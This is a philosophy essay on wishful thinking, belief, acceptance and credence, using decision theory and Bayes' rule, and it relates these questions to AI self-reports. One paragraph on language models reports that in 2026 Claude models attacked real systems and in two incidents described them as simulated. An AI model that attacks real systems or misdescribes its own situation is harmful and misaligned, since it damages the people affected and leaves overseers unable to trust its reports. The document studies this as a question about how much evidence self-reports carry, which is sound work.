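# Wishful thinking in belief and in decision, and what it means for AI self-reports

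## Belief, desire, decision and wishful thinking

Wishful thinking is believing something, or believing it more strongly, because one wants it to be true. Most people consider it a mistake. Many philosophers explain the mistake by what we will call the split, the thesis that what a person wants may properly guide what she does but not what she believes. Evaluating the split requires distinguishing belief, hope, decision and plain talk, which people don't clearly separate in everyday speech.

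A woman has had a blood test for a serious disease, and the clinic will ring with the result on Friday. She very much wants good news, and this want is a *desire*. On the account that *A Puzzle About Desire* finds most promising, a desire is a preference between two ways the world might be. She prefers the one in which she is healthy to the one in which she is ill, whatever she thinks of her chances. Her *credence* is her degree of belief, which can be written as a probability from 0 to 1, say 0.2 that she has the disease. If her credence that she is healthy is high enough, people will say she *believes* she is healthy, though nobody can point to the exact threshold. She also has a *decision* to make about whether to book a summer holiday. She may plan as if her good health were settled. This is *acceptance*, which means treating a claim as true when acting or reasoning, whether or not one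 believes it. When her sister asks how she is, she answers that it is surely nothing. That answer is an *assertion*, and it may express what she believes, what she has chosen to accept, or neither, as when she only wants her sister to stop worrying.

### Belief and acceptance

Acceptance is the least familiar of these, and philosophers usually explain it by contrast with belief. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, treats a belief as a set of tendencies. Someone who believes a claim tends to say yes when asked about it, to feel that it is so when she considers it, to believe what she takes to follow from it, to reason from it, to be surprised if it proves false, and to act in ways that would serve her goals if it were true. Fear, tact or distraction can block any of these tendencies. A belief is also something a person finds herself with. Alston remarks that if he tried to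 make himself believe, right away, that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts, he would not know what button to push. He can influence his beliefs only indirectly, for instance by choosing which considerations to look at.

Alston drew the contrast mainly from L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). In Cohen's definition, which Alston quotes, to accept a claim is "to have or adopt a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it. The person includes the claim among her premises for deciding what to do or think in some context, and she can do so without feeling it to be true. Alston gives the example of a defensive captain in American football who has to predict the other side's next play. Judging from experience, he accepts that it will be a run through the middle and lines up his players to meet it. He does not feel sure of it, so he does not believe it outright.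 Within limits, he could also choose whether to accept it, whereas he could not choose in that way whether to believe it. He could not have accepted, for example, that the quarterback would run the wrong way with the ball. Alston also distinguishes acceptance from a bare working hypothesis, which involves less commitment, but the wider sense of "acceptance" given above covers both.

What a person accepts can also change from one context to another while her credence stays the same. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, and that this is neither mere supposition nor mere pretence. The patient might accept that she is well when she books a refundable holiday but not when she considers cancelling her follow-up appointment, because a mistake would be more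 serious there. Her credence that she is ill is 0.2 on both occasions.

Some philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance less sharply. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* agrees that the two differ but argues that acceptance is a kind of belief because it rests on belief. If that is right, a wish that guides what someone accepts also guides one kind of belief, and defenders of the distinction would have to specify which kind they mean to protect from wishes.

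Cohen also asked which of the two attitudes an assertion expresses, and which a jury's verdict expresses. A juror may feel certain that the defendant did it and still vote to acquit, because the evidence she can lawfully consider is not enough to convict. Anyone who infers her belief from her vote will be wrong, even though she has not lied.

### Wishful thinking and its neighbours

Suppose the patient's credence that she is ill falls from 0.2 to 0.05 between Monday and Thursday, with no new information, because she cannot bear the thought of illness. The cause of this change makes it wishful thinking. A belief can be pleasant without being wishful. Wishful beliefs can also be true, and the patient may well turn out to be healthy.

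Motivated reasoning is handling evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one has a motive to reach. It is one route to wishful thinking, as when the patient spends an evening reading about false alarms and closes every page that mentions complications. Kunda (1990), in *The case for motivated reasoning*, distinguished two motives. The wish to be accurate leads people to use the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate, while the wish to reach a particular conclusion leads them to use the ones most likely to yield it. She also proposed that people reach the conclusions they want only as far as they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. The patient may be reading to find such a justification.

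A belief can be motivated without being wishful, because people sometimes have a motive to believe what they do not want to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes a jealous husband who comes to believe, on scant and ambiguous evidence, that his wife is having an affair, though he does not want this to be true. One explanation, from the philosopher Alfred Mele, is that the husband dreads looking a fool, and so considers it worse to trust her wrongly than to suspect her wrongly.

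Self-deception requires more than wishful thinking, but philosophers disagree about what else it requires. At a minimum, a motive or emotion leads someone to hold a false belief against the evidence, and her behaviour may suggest some awareness of the truth. Some philosophers say that the self-deceiver intends to deceive herself and the wishful thinker does not. Others don't require an intention and say that the self-deceiver recognises evidence against her belief, or at least has more of it than the wishful thinker does. The encyclopedia describes Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist who denies that she has cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes uncharacteristically effusive letters, as though she were about to leave. Mele thinks she believes she is well but also thinks there is a significant chance that she is not. Other philosophers hold that she sincerely says she is healthy without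 believing it, or that she is mistaken about her own mind and only believes that she believes it. Her conduct conflicts with what she says, and asking her again would not settle what she believes.

Rationalisation is a fault in explanation, in which a person gives reasons for an action or view that are not what produced it. For example, a patient skips an appointment out of dread and says that work was busy. Even if work was busy, that is not why the patient skipped the appointment.

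Hope and optimism need not involve any fault. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), hope combines a desire for an outcome with a belief that the outcome is possible, so a patient can hope for a miraculous cure that she does not expect. (Many philosophers think hope requires something more, since people can want an outcome and think it possible without hoping for it.) An optimist wants the outcome and thinks it more likely than not, or at least more likely than the evidence leads other people to think, and she may be right. A patient is an optimist if she wants to be healthy and has a credence of 0.8 that she is. If that credence is based on her age and symptoms, it is not wishful.

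### How desire enters a decision

Decision theory gives desire and belief separate places in a choice. According to expected utility theory, a person should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula for an act *A* as

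$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here *O* is the set of possible outcomes, *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the person does *A*, and the utility *U*(*o*) is a number representing how much she prefers that outcome. Theorists often take the probabilities to be her credences, though the mathematics works equally well with objective chances. Her preferences need not be selfish.

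The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She would rather be dry than wet, and would rather not carry the umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.6.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

She should take it. Now give her slightly different tastes: 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet, 8 for walking dry with free hands. She ranks the outcomes in the same order as before and her credence in rain has not moved, but taking the umbrella now scores 4, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. She should leave it. The change in her desires did all the work. (It also shows that utilities carry more information than a ranking, since the distances between them count.)

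A change in the probabilities can also reverse the advice. If her credence in rain drops to 0.4 in the table, leaving the umbrella scores 6 against 5. That is fine if a new forecast lowered her credence, but if her longing for a dry walk lowered it, her desire is counted twice, once through the 10 and once through the probability. The dispute over the split is largely about whether that can ever be proper.

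The separation is harder to secure than the table suggests. It seems plain that a person can believe one thing and want its opposite, as any patient with bad news does. Yet *A Puzzle About Desire* derives the contrary from four plausible assumptions about an ideally rational person, where "wants" means wants wholeheartedly, all things considered:

1. She knows what she believes.
2. For any claim she considers, she wants to believe it only if it is true.
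3. If she wants it to be the case that *Q* if *P*, and she knows that *P*, then she wants *Q*.
4. She never wants both a thing and its opposite.

Suppose the patient believes she is ill and wants not to be. By the second assumption, she wants it to be the case that she is ill if she believes she is. She knows she believes it, so she wants to be ill, which conflicts with her wish to be well. The paper rejects this conclusion as unacceptable but finds each assumption hard to give up, and it argues that decision theory faces a version of the puzzle too. The comparative account of desire, on which the patient prefers how things would be if she were well, blocks the argument, but the paper considers the account too undeveloped to be a definitive solution.

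### How evidence enters a credence

The probabilities in a decision have to come from somewhere, and Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change them. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. In the odds form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, for a claim *H* and a piece of evidence *E*,

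$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

The vertical bar means "given". The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a positive result on a medical test, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

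*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives numbers that fit the woman waiting for her call. The prior odds that she is ill are 1 to 4, and the test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy ones. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves the odds to 3 to 4 and should raise her credence that she is ill from 0.2 to 3/7, or about 0.43. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 10% to 70%, or 1/7, which would move the odds to 1 to 28 and lower her credence to about 0.03. Her strong desire for a negative result is not an input to either calculation.

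The same rule applies when the evidence is what somebody says. A receptionist who tells every anxious caller that things look fine is as likely to say so to the sick as to the healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the patient's odds should stay at 1 to 4. To *discount* a report is to give it less weight as evidence than its plain content would carry. The patient should discount the receptionist's words, but not believe the opposite without some reason to think that she reassures sick callers more often than healthy ones.

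### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether desire should guide belief is a question about norms. Evidentialists answer no, because they hold that only evidence bears on what one ought to believe. Pragmatists hold that the practical benefits of a belief can be reasons to hold it. Bradley (2023), in *Reasons for Belief in Context*, tries to dissolve the dispute by making reasons relative to goals. There are epistemic reasons for belief given the goal of believing truly, and practical reasons given a practical goal.

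Evidence on whether desire in fact guides belief has to come from psychology. Kunda thought there was considerable evidence that people are more likely to arrive at the conclusions they want. But it is hard to tell exactly what a wish has changed. If the patient bets a friend that her result will be good, she may have become more confident, or she may just have picked the side she would enjoy winning, and someone who sees only the bet cannot tell which.

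*If a speaker's desires or training shaped a report, how much evidence does the report provide?* This is the listener's question, and a likelihood ratio would answer it. Answering the questions about norms and psychology does not settle it. Two patients' reports can be unreliable for different reasons. One patient's credence follows the evidence perfectly, but she tells her sister a comforting falsehood. The other honestly tells her sister what she believes, but wishing produced the belief.

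The question about reports now also arises for large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots and software agents. Developers train them partly with *reward*, a score used in training to make some of a model's outputs more likely. The model need not want reward in any sense. Many models write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. A *self-report* is a model's statement about its own situation, beliefs, reasons or behaviour. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognising, or saying, that it is in a test. What a model says about this can be wrong on the most important point, whether the systems it acts on are real. In 2026, Claude models, built by the company Anthropic, attacked real systems and in two of the incidents described them as simulated.

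## Why desire is said to have no place in belief

A desire can seem to favour a belief in two ways. The patient waiting for her blood test wants to be healthy, and she may also want to believe that she is healthy, because the belief would let her sleep at night until Friday. In *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, Kelly (2002) used this difference to distinguish wishful thinking from believing for practical reasons. A wishful thinker believes something because things would be better if it were true, whereas someone who believed for practical reasons would do so because things would be better if she held the belief.

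Hardly anyone defends wishful thinking in this sense. Siegel, in *How is wishful seeing like wishful thinking?*, notes that wanting something to be so is not generally evidence that it is so, and doubts that anyone reasoning openly with herself could treat the desire as support. The benefits of holding a belief are harder to dismiss as reasons to hold it, and most arguments for the split are controversial because they are meant to exclude those benefits too.

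### Clifford's shipowner

The best-known argument is a moral one. W. K. Clifford, a British mathematician and philosopher, gave it in "The Ethics of Belief", which began as an address to the Metaphysical Society in 1876. In his example, a shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old and not well built, and it has often needed repairs. People have suggested that it may not be seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He gets rid of his doubts by reflecting that the ship has come home safely from many voyages and that Providence will surely protect the families on board. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

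Clifford held the owner guilty of the deaths. His sincerity was no defence, because he had no right to believe what he did on the evidence he had. Clifford then changed the ending so that the ship arrives safely, and held that the owner would be just as guilty, though nobody would find him out. He concluded that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." His reasoning, applied to wishes, goes roughly like this:

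1. People act on their beliefs, so a belief held on too little evidence exposes others to harm.
2. No belief is so trivial or private that it could never do this, if only by making the believer more credulous.
3. It is wrong to expose others to harm for the sake of one's own comfort or profit.
4. A wish that something be true is not evidence for it.
5. So it is wrong to believe something because one wishes it to be true.

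Clifford anticipated the objection to premise 1 that the owner's crime was sending the ship out, since his belief that it was safe would have harmed nobody if he had paid for the overhaul anyway. He agreed that the owner had a duty to inspect the ship whatever he believed. But he did not think the belief could be separated from the action so easily, because a man who already believes one side of a question, or even wants to, cannot investigate it as fairly as a man in real doubt.

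That reply is too strong. Kelly describes a parent who lies awake because she does not believe that her child has arrived safely, and who phones in order to acquire that belief. She wants a particular answer, but the call is a fair test of whether the child has arrived. Siegel makes the same point about someone who investigates a hypothesis because he hopes it is true, and ends up believing it on strong evidence. Wishes often spoil an inquiry, and when hundreds of lives depend on the inquiry, that danger is reason enough to condemn the shipowner, but it is not reason enough to condemn everyone whose wishes lead them to inquire.

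Clifford's argument also rests on the harm that beliefs do, which is an odd basis for keeping practical considerations out of belief. Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, calls Clifford's famous sentence a moralised version of evidentialism. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, argues that every valid prescription about which beliefs to adopt comes from moral, personal or other general values, and that belief has no norms of its own. If he is right, benefits can count in favour of a belief just as harms count against it, and a comforting belief that endangers nobody may be acceptable. Clifford would appeal to premise 2 and say that every such lapse feeds a habit of credulity. That is an empirical claim, and it seems unlikely to hold for every comforting belief.

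### Direction of fit

The remaining arguments are that wishful belief is faulty for reasons unrelated to harm. One starts from an example in G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But suppose both lists have butter on them and the man has bought margarine. The man should correct the mistake by changing what is in his basket, and the detective should correct it by changing his list.

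Philosophers say that the two lists have opposite *directions of fit*. A belief is like the detective's record and a desire is like the shopping list. Michael Smith, a later philosopher, described the contrast by how the two states behave. A belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to persist and to move her to change things. The argument for the split is then:

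1. A belief should match the world, whereas a desire has no such duty to match it.
2. If a state should match the world, only signs of how the world is can be reasons for it.
3. Wanting something to be so is not generally a sign that it is so, and nor is the fact that believing it would be pleasant.
4. So neither of these is a reason to believe it.

Smith's description does not support premise 1 as it stands, because it describes a tendency to which wishful thinkers are exceptions. If the patient reads about complications and still believes that she is well, her belief has not disappeared in response to the evidence, but it is still a belief. In *The Revisability View of Belief*, Helton distinguishes the claim that beliefs do respond to evidence from the claim that they ought to. The split depends on the second claim.

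Even if beliefs ought to match the world, premise 2 does not follow. A map ought to match the ground, but a government at war may have an excellent reason to print one that leaves out an airbase. A defender of the argument can answer that this is a reason to print the map, which is an action, and not a reason to regard the map as accurate. That answer seems right to me, but only because it distinguishes reasons for a state from reasons for producing it, and the idea of direction of fit does not provide that distinction. Direction of fit also gave little help with the puzzle about wanting the opposite of what one believes, which *A Puzzle About Desire* concludes it does not solve.

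### Whether anyone can believe at will

Alston's remark that he would not know what button to push describes a limitation that people happen to have, like being unable to blush at will. Williams (1973), in *Deciding to believe*, tried to show that a wish cannot produce a belief in the way it produces an action. He thought that believing at will was impossible in a deeper way, because beliefs aim at truth.

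By this slogan he meant three fairly modest things, according to *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course. People can assess beliefs as true or false, to believe something is to believe that it is true, and saying "I believe that it's raining" is a qualified way of saying that it is raining. The handout finds two arguments in his main passage. The more cautious one concerns what happens after someone has acquired a belief at will. Slightly simplified, it runs:

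1. If a person can believe things at will, she must be able to know that she can.
2. If she can know this, she can sometimes know of a particular belief that she acquired it at will and still holds it on that basis.
3. Anyone who acquires a belief at will acquires it regardless of whether it is true.
4. Nobody can know that she holds a belief which she acquired regardless of its truth and still holds on that basis.
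5. So nobody can believe things at will.

Suppose the patient decides on Monday to believe that she is healthy. On Tuesday she remembers deciding, and she knows that her decision had nothing to do with the state of her blood. If nothing else supports the belief, she can hardly go on thinking it is true.

The handout considers forgetting as a possible counterexample to premise 2. People know that they can forget things, though nobody can know of a particular fact that she has forgotten it while still forgetting it. But people do not forget on purpose, and they normally know what they can do by knowing what they are doing, so the comparison does little to weaken the premise. Premise 3 is more doubtful. Perhaps people can choose what to believe only when the evidence leaves a question open, as some readers think William James held. Someone with this limited power would never have chosen a belief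 against the evidence, so she would not have acquired it with complete disregard for the truth. A defender of Williams can reply that the choice she made once the evidence ran out still had nothing to do with the truth. This reply is stronger if we think in terms of credences. Evidence that leaves a question open supports a middling credence, and the person who "chooses to believe" moves away from that credence without being able to say what justifies the move.

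The bolder argument is about acquiring a belief. Williams doubted that anyone could, in full consciousness, will to acquire a belief regardless of its truth and still think of it as a belief. According to the handout, this may be ambiguous. The patient might will *that she believe she is healthy whether or not she is*, which does sound incoherent. Or she might simply will to believe that she is healthy, and be ready to do so whether or not she is. Believing at will requires only this simpler act, which is much less obviously impossible.

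The slogan also leaves a gap, because what someone imagines or supposes can be assessed as true or false too, and imagining does not aim at truth. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) gave a more demanding account. Believing, assuming and imagining all involve regarding a claim as true, but to think of an attitude as a belief is to think of it as regulated by truth, and to apply the standard that it is correct if and only if the claim is true. If the patient is ill, she makes a mistake by believing that she is healthy, but not by imagining it. On this account, whatever she could adopt on Monday by sheer decision would be closer to acceptance than to belief.

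Nearly everyone agrees that people can still change their beliefs indirectly, for example by spending time with believers, as Pascal advised, or by visiting a hypnotist. But this is not believing at will, just as a person who makes herself blush by walking into an embarrassing situation has not blushed at will.

### Transparency

When the patient asks herself whether to believe that she is healthy, she finds herself thinking about her symptoms, her age and the reliability of the test. A question about what to believe has turned into a question about her body. Philosophers call this *transparency*. In the definition in *Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011), a later handout for the Harvard course, the question whether to believe something immediately gives way, when a person reasons about it for herself, to the question whether it is true. (Richard Moran uses the word for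 a related point about self-knowledge. When someone asks a person whether she believes it will rain, she normally answers by thinking about the weather and not by inspecting her mind.)

Shah (2003), in *How Truth Governs Belief*, noticed that finding out that something is true also settles whether to believe it. If truth were an optional goal of belief, a patient who found out that she was healthy would need an extra step before believing it. She would have to reason that it would be good to believe the truth about her health, which nobody needs to do.

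Shah (2006), in *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, used this against pragmatists. He proposed that transparency reflects a truth about the concept of belief, namely that truth is its standard of correctness. Anyone who understands that she is deciding what to *believe* already applies that standard. The argument can be put as follows:

1. When a person deliberates about whether to believe something, only considerations that bear on its truth can settle the matter for her.
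2. A consideration is a reason for her to believe something only if it could move her in that deliberation.
3. Her wish that it be true does not generally bear on its truth, and nor does the benefit of believing it.
4. So neither is a reason for her to believe it.

Premise 2 is the *deliberative constraint*. Gava notes in the lecture slides *Shah, A New Argument for Evidentialism* that Shah's understanding of transparency requires this constraint.

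*Belief Without Evidence* (2005), a blog post responding to Shah, objects that premise 1 holds only if we artificially restrict what counts as deliberating about belief. If a millionaire offers the patient a fortune for believing that she is healthy, she may think hard about whether to believe it, with the money prominent in her thoughts. Shah's defenders can say that she is then deliberating about whether to *make herself* believe it. This is plausible, but it brings premise 1 close to being true by definition, and a pragmatist need not accept the definition. The blog post proposes a weaker principle, that when a person attends to one of her beliefs, she must believe that she has adequate evidence for it. This fits Kunda's view that people need a justification for the conclusions they want. A wish could then sustain a belief for years if the believer thought she had adequate evidence or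 seldom attended to the belief.

Others accept transparency but reject Shah's explanation. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, argue that the most plausible norm for forming beliefs through deliberation cannot explain transparency. One possible difficulty is that people often recognise a norm and break it, as drivers do with speed limits, whereas the patient does not seem able to recognise that she is ill and then decide, on other grounds, to believe that she is well. If something about how minds work explains transparency better than a norm does, transparency is weaker evidence about what reasons people have.

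### The wrong kind of reason

The distinction between a reason to believe something and a reason to bring the belief about has now come up several times. Hieronymi (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, tried to explain it. Her example is a crime that the butler may have committed. The butler wanted revenge, which is a reason to believe that he did it. Now suppose that a mob will kill you unless you give convincing testimony against him, and that you are a terrible liar. Believing that he did it would save your life, and this too seems to count in favour of believing it. If a reason is simply a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude, as many philosophers say, then both are reasons for the belief. Hieronymi suggested that a reason is instead a consideration that bears on a question. Her argument, in outline, is:

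1. A reason is a consideration that bears on a question.
2. To settle for oneself, positively, the question whether the butler did it is to believe that he did it.
3. The right kind of reason for an attitude bears on the question that one settles in forming the attitude.
4. The fact that the belief would save your life bears on a different question, whether the belief would be good to have. If you settle that question, you believe that it would be good to believe in his guilt, and you may still not believe in it.
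5. So the fact that the belief would save your life is the wrong kind of reason for believing that he did it. It is a reason to bring it about that you believe it.

A pragmatist will ask why we should adopt this account of reasons. If supposing something would advance an argument, that is a reason to suppose it, so why is the fact that believing something would advance your career not a reason to believe it? Hieronymi thinks it is no answer merely to relabel practical reasons for belief as reasons for wanting or trying to believe. Persson defends treating them this way in *Primary and Secondary Reasons*, using his own account of which attitude a reason is for. Hieronymi's answer is that supposing resembles an action. A person who finds good reason to suppose something can decide to suppose it, but being convinced that a belief would be useful does not give a person that belief. Useful beliefs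 are "justified" only in the sense that falling asleep or falling in love might be, because one has good reason to bring them about.

Hieronymi concedes that this only begins to explain why the right reasons should be the ones she identifies. *Does Truth Govern Belief?* (2005), a companion to the blog post on transparency, accepts a distinction between reasons for believing and reasons for the thing believed, but rejects the view that only signs of truth are relevant to deliberating about what to believe. So a pragmatist can accept the distinction and still hold that both kinds are reasons for belief. Hieronymi later defended her solution against the philosopher Mark Schroeder in *The Use of Reasons in Thought*.

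Her account allows the value of a belief to count as evidence in unusual cases. Suppose you are interviewing people to run a propaganda campaign, and one candidate soon convinces you that it would be good to believe she is the best person for the job. Her success in making you want this belief is evidence that it is true. A desire can therefore bear on whether something is true, but only as evidence, in the same way as any other fact.

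Kelly reached a similar conclusion by asking what people can base their beliefs on. A practical consideration can be part of the history of a belief without being its basis. Suppose someone offers you a large sum of money to believe that the lights in your office are on. You can walk over and turn them on. You acquire the belief because of the money, but you base it on what you see. Kelly's test is to ask what would make a person give the belief up. He imagines an agnostic who decides that religious belief would be to her advantage, takes part in rituals for years and becomes a sincere believer. Then a despot comes to power and persecutes believers. Her belief is now a serious disadvantage, but she does not lose it, which suggests that its advantages were never its basis. If the despot had arrived while she was still trying to believe, she would have abandoned the attempt, because those advantages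 were her reason for trying.

The test gives a less clear result for wishful thinking. A man may believe his novel is brilliant only because he badly wants it to be, and see its faults as soon as he stops caring about it. By Kelly's test, the wish looks like the basis of his belief. Kelly could reply that the wish never served the man as a reason, since he would have defended the novel by pointing to its plot and characters. That seems right, but it means the claim covers only what people can treat as reasons, so desires could still sustain beliefs in other ways.

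Kelly extended his claim to other attitudes. A person facing a wild animal that attacks when it smells fear would be safer if she were not afraid, but she cannot stop being afraid for that reason. Kelly says that if he regretted wasting a chance to meet someone famous, he might waste fewer chances in future. But his girlfriend, hoping to make him regret it, would describe what he had missed, not the advantages of regret. The same may be true of intentions. A government might find it useful to *intend* to retaliate, as a deterrent, without thinking that it should retaliate. *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, however, denies that reasons to believe and reasons to intend are alike in this way. Kelly makes an exception for supposing. Planners may reasonably decide to suppose that an unlikely disaster will happen, because being unprepared would be terrible. So even on a strict version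 of the split, desires may properly influence what people suppose or accept.

Kelly also found the mistake of judging attitudes by their consequences in respected arguments. The historian of science Gerald Holton argued that great physicists, including Einstein and Planck, sometimes held on to theories against strong evidence, and that science needed them to. Holton took this to show that such beliefs could be rational. Kelly thinks it shows only that irrational beliefs are sometimes good for science, just as an athlete's overconfidence may be good for her performance. He makes the same objection to the Dutch book argument, a standard defence of the rules of probability. According to this argument, credences must obey the rules because people who violate them will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Evidentialists who agree with Kelly need some other defence of those rules.

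### Unable to believe for a reason, or no reason to believe

A person can have a reason that they cannot act on. Schroeder describes a man who loves successful surprise parties and hates all other parties. His friends are waiting in his living room to surprise him. That seems to be a reason for him to go home, but he could never go home for that reason, because learning of it would spoil the surprise. A defender of the deliberative constraint has to say that the party gives the man no reason to go home, and only gives his friends a reason to get him there. Many people will find that hard to accept.

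Williams's argument, if it succeeds, therefore shows only that nobody can believe something simply because she wants to, not that she has no reason to believe it. The same is true of transparency, taken as an observation about how people deliberate, and of Kelly's claim that nobody can base a belief on practical considerations. Shah adds the deliberative constraint to conclude that there is no such reason. Kelly adds the principle that only what a person bases a belief on can make it rational. He claims only to have shifted the burden of proof, and he has no confident explanation of why beliefs cannot rest on practical considerations, beyond suggesting that this is part of what makes them beliefs.

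Hieronymi's argument directly supports the stronger conclusion because it is about what a reason for belief is. The argument from direction of fit would also support it if its second premise were secure. Clifford's argument concludes that believing without evidence is wrong, and forbidding this would be pointless if nobody could do it.

All of these arguments give good grounds for denying that the patient's wish to be healthy is a reason to believe that she is. Pragmatists can accept that the wish is not evidence, because they appeal to the good that a belief would do. Pragmatists such as Susanna Rinard deny that reasons for belief must bear on truth, so an argument that assumes they must will not persuade them.

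### Counting a wish twice

The umbrella example pointed to another argument against letting wishes into credences, which requires no theory of reasons. Suppose that a director has to decide whether to launch a product. Success would be worth 100 to her and failure would cost her 60, in units of utility that already reflect how much she wants the launch to succeed. Not launching is worth 0. Her evidence supports a credence of 0.3 that it will succeed, so the expected value of launching is

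$$0.3 \times 100 - 0.7 \times 60 = 30 - 42 = -12$$

She should not launch. Over the following week, her longing for success raises her credence to 0.5, though she has learned nothing new. The calculation becomes

$$0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 60 = 50 - 30 = +20$$

and launching now looks like a good idea. The point at which the decision changes is a credence of 0.375, and her wish has carried her past it. But the wish was already in the 100. With her credence still at 0.3, the launch would have an expected value of +20 only if success were worth about 207 to her. By letting the wish into her credence as well, she has chosen as though she wanted success twice as much as she does.

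Separating credences from utilities does not require her to care less about the launch. If she wants success more, she can assign it a higher utility. If success were worth 150 to her, launching would have an expected value of +3 at a credence of 0.3, and she could reasonably go ahead.

Her credence also affects choices in which her wish should play no further part. Suppose an insurer offers to pay her 60 if the launch fails, for a premium of 35. Her evidence supports a 0.7 probability of failure, which makes the policy worth 42 to her, so she should buy it. But if her enthusiasm for the product lowers her estimate to 0.5, she values the policy at only 30 and turns it down.

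This argument covers only her wish that the launch succeed, which the utilities already include. They leave out the benefits of being confident. Suppose that confidence would make the weeks before the launch more pleasant, and that this is worth 5 to her. If it would also lead her to launch, the total is −12 + 5 = −7, and she would do better to keep the credence of 0.3 that her evidence supports and cancel. If the pleasure were worth 15, the total would be +3, and a pragmatist could say that she has reason to be confident. (If confidence would also make success more likely, as with self-fulfilling beliefs, the 0.3 itself would have to change.) Both totals are calculated with the credence of 0.3. She needs that credence to work out whether a higher one would benefit her, and once hers has risen to 0.5, she will get the total wrong.

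## The case for practical reasons to believe

Under one set of numbers, the director who would enjoy feeling confident about her launch stood to gain from that confidence. Pragmatists say this kind of gain is a reason to believe something, just as it would be a reason to take a holiday.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician, gave the most famous argument of this kind in his *Pensées*, which appeared in 1670, after his death. He supposed that reason cannot settle whether God exists, and he treated belief as a bet. Leaving out any punishment for unbelievers, and writing *p* for the credence that God exists, the bet looks like this:

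| | God exists (*p*) | God does not exist (1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | infinite gain | small loss |
| Do not believe | nothing | nothing |

Believing has infinite expected utility for any *p* greater than 0. The argument appeals to the payoffs of believing in God, so even someone who would rather there were no God could find it persuasive. The argument is therefore not wishful thinking in Kelly's sense.

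Pascal's wager gives people a motive to raise their credence in *p*, but it doesn't raise that credence. Someone who starts with *p* at 0.01 still has it at 0.01 after following the reasoning to the end. Pascal saw this, and advised such people to take holy water and have masses said until belief came. This is advice about how to act, and the split between belief and decision already allows desires to guide action. An evidentialist could therefore agree with every step and still deny that the wager gives anyone a reason to believe.

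The infinite prize also leaves evidence with almost no role, since any credence above 0 gives the same answer. There is also some probability of a god who punishes believers, and if the punishment is infinite, the expected value may be undefined. Finite gains and losses avoid both problems. Suppose belief would gain 1,000 if God exists and lose 5 if he does not. A credence of 0.01 then gives an expected value of 10 − 4.95, or about +5, while a credence of 0.004 gives 4 − 4.98, or about −1, so evidence can determine whether the bet is worth taking.

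### James's genuine options

William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, answered Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896), which gives desire a much smaller role than its title suggests. He called a choice between two hypotheses a *genuine option* when it is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if the person could seriously believe either hypothesis, forced if she cannot avoid choosing, and momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the decision is irreversible. James held that our wishes and fears may properly decide a genuine option when it "cannot by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds". He added that they must, because leaving the question open is also a decision that our feelings make.

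These conditions do not help the patient waiting for her blood test result. Her question is live and the stakes are high, but she can wait until Friday, when a phone call will give her evidence. James excluded most scientific questions for a similar reason, but he thought religious belief met his conditions. He also defended beliefs that help make themselves true, such as a climber's confidence before a leap, but these raise separate problems.

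His argument against Clifford was that a believer has two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that they can conflict. Suppose believing a truth is worth *T*, believing a falsehood costs *E*, and suspending judgement is worth 0. With a credence of *p*, believing is worthwhile if

$$pT - (1-p)E > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{E}{T+E}$$

If errors are nine times as bad as truths are good, a person should believe only what she considers more than 90% likely. If they matter equally, she can believe anything she considers more than 50% likely. The evidence determines how likely a claim is, but not how much errors matter relative to truths, so Clifford's caution also expressed a preference, which James described as a horror of being duped.

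On this reading, a person's wishes can affect whether she believes something without changing her credence. *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* (Quanbeck and Worsnip 2025) defends a view of this general kind, on which practical factors shift a sort of threshold for belief without changing what is epistemically justified. Evidentialists can concede much of this and still insist that practical factors should not affect the credence itself. They can also point out that James measured how live a hypothesis is by a person's willingness to act on it, which makes his "belief" sound rather like acceptance.

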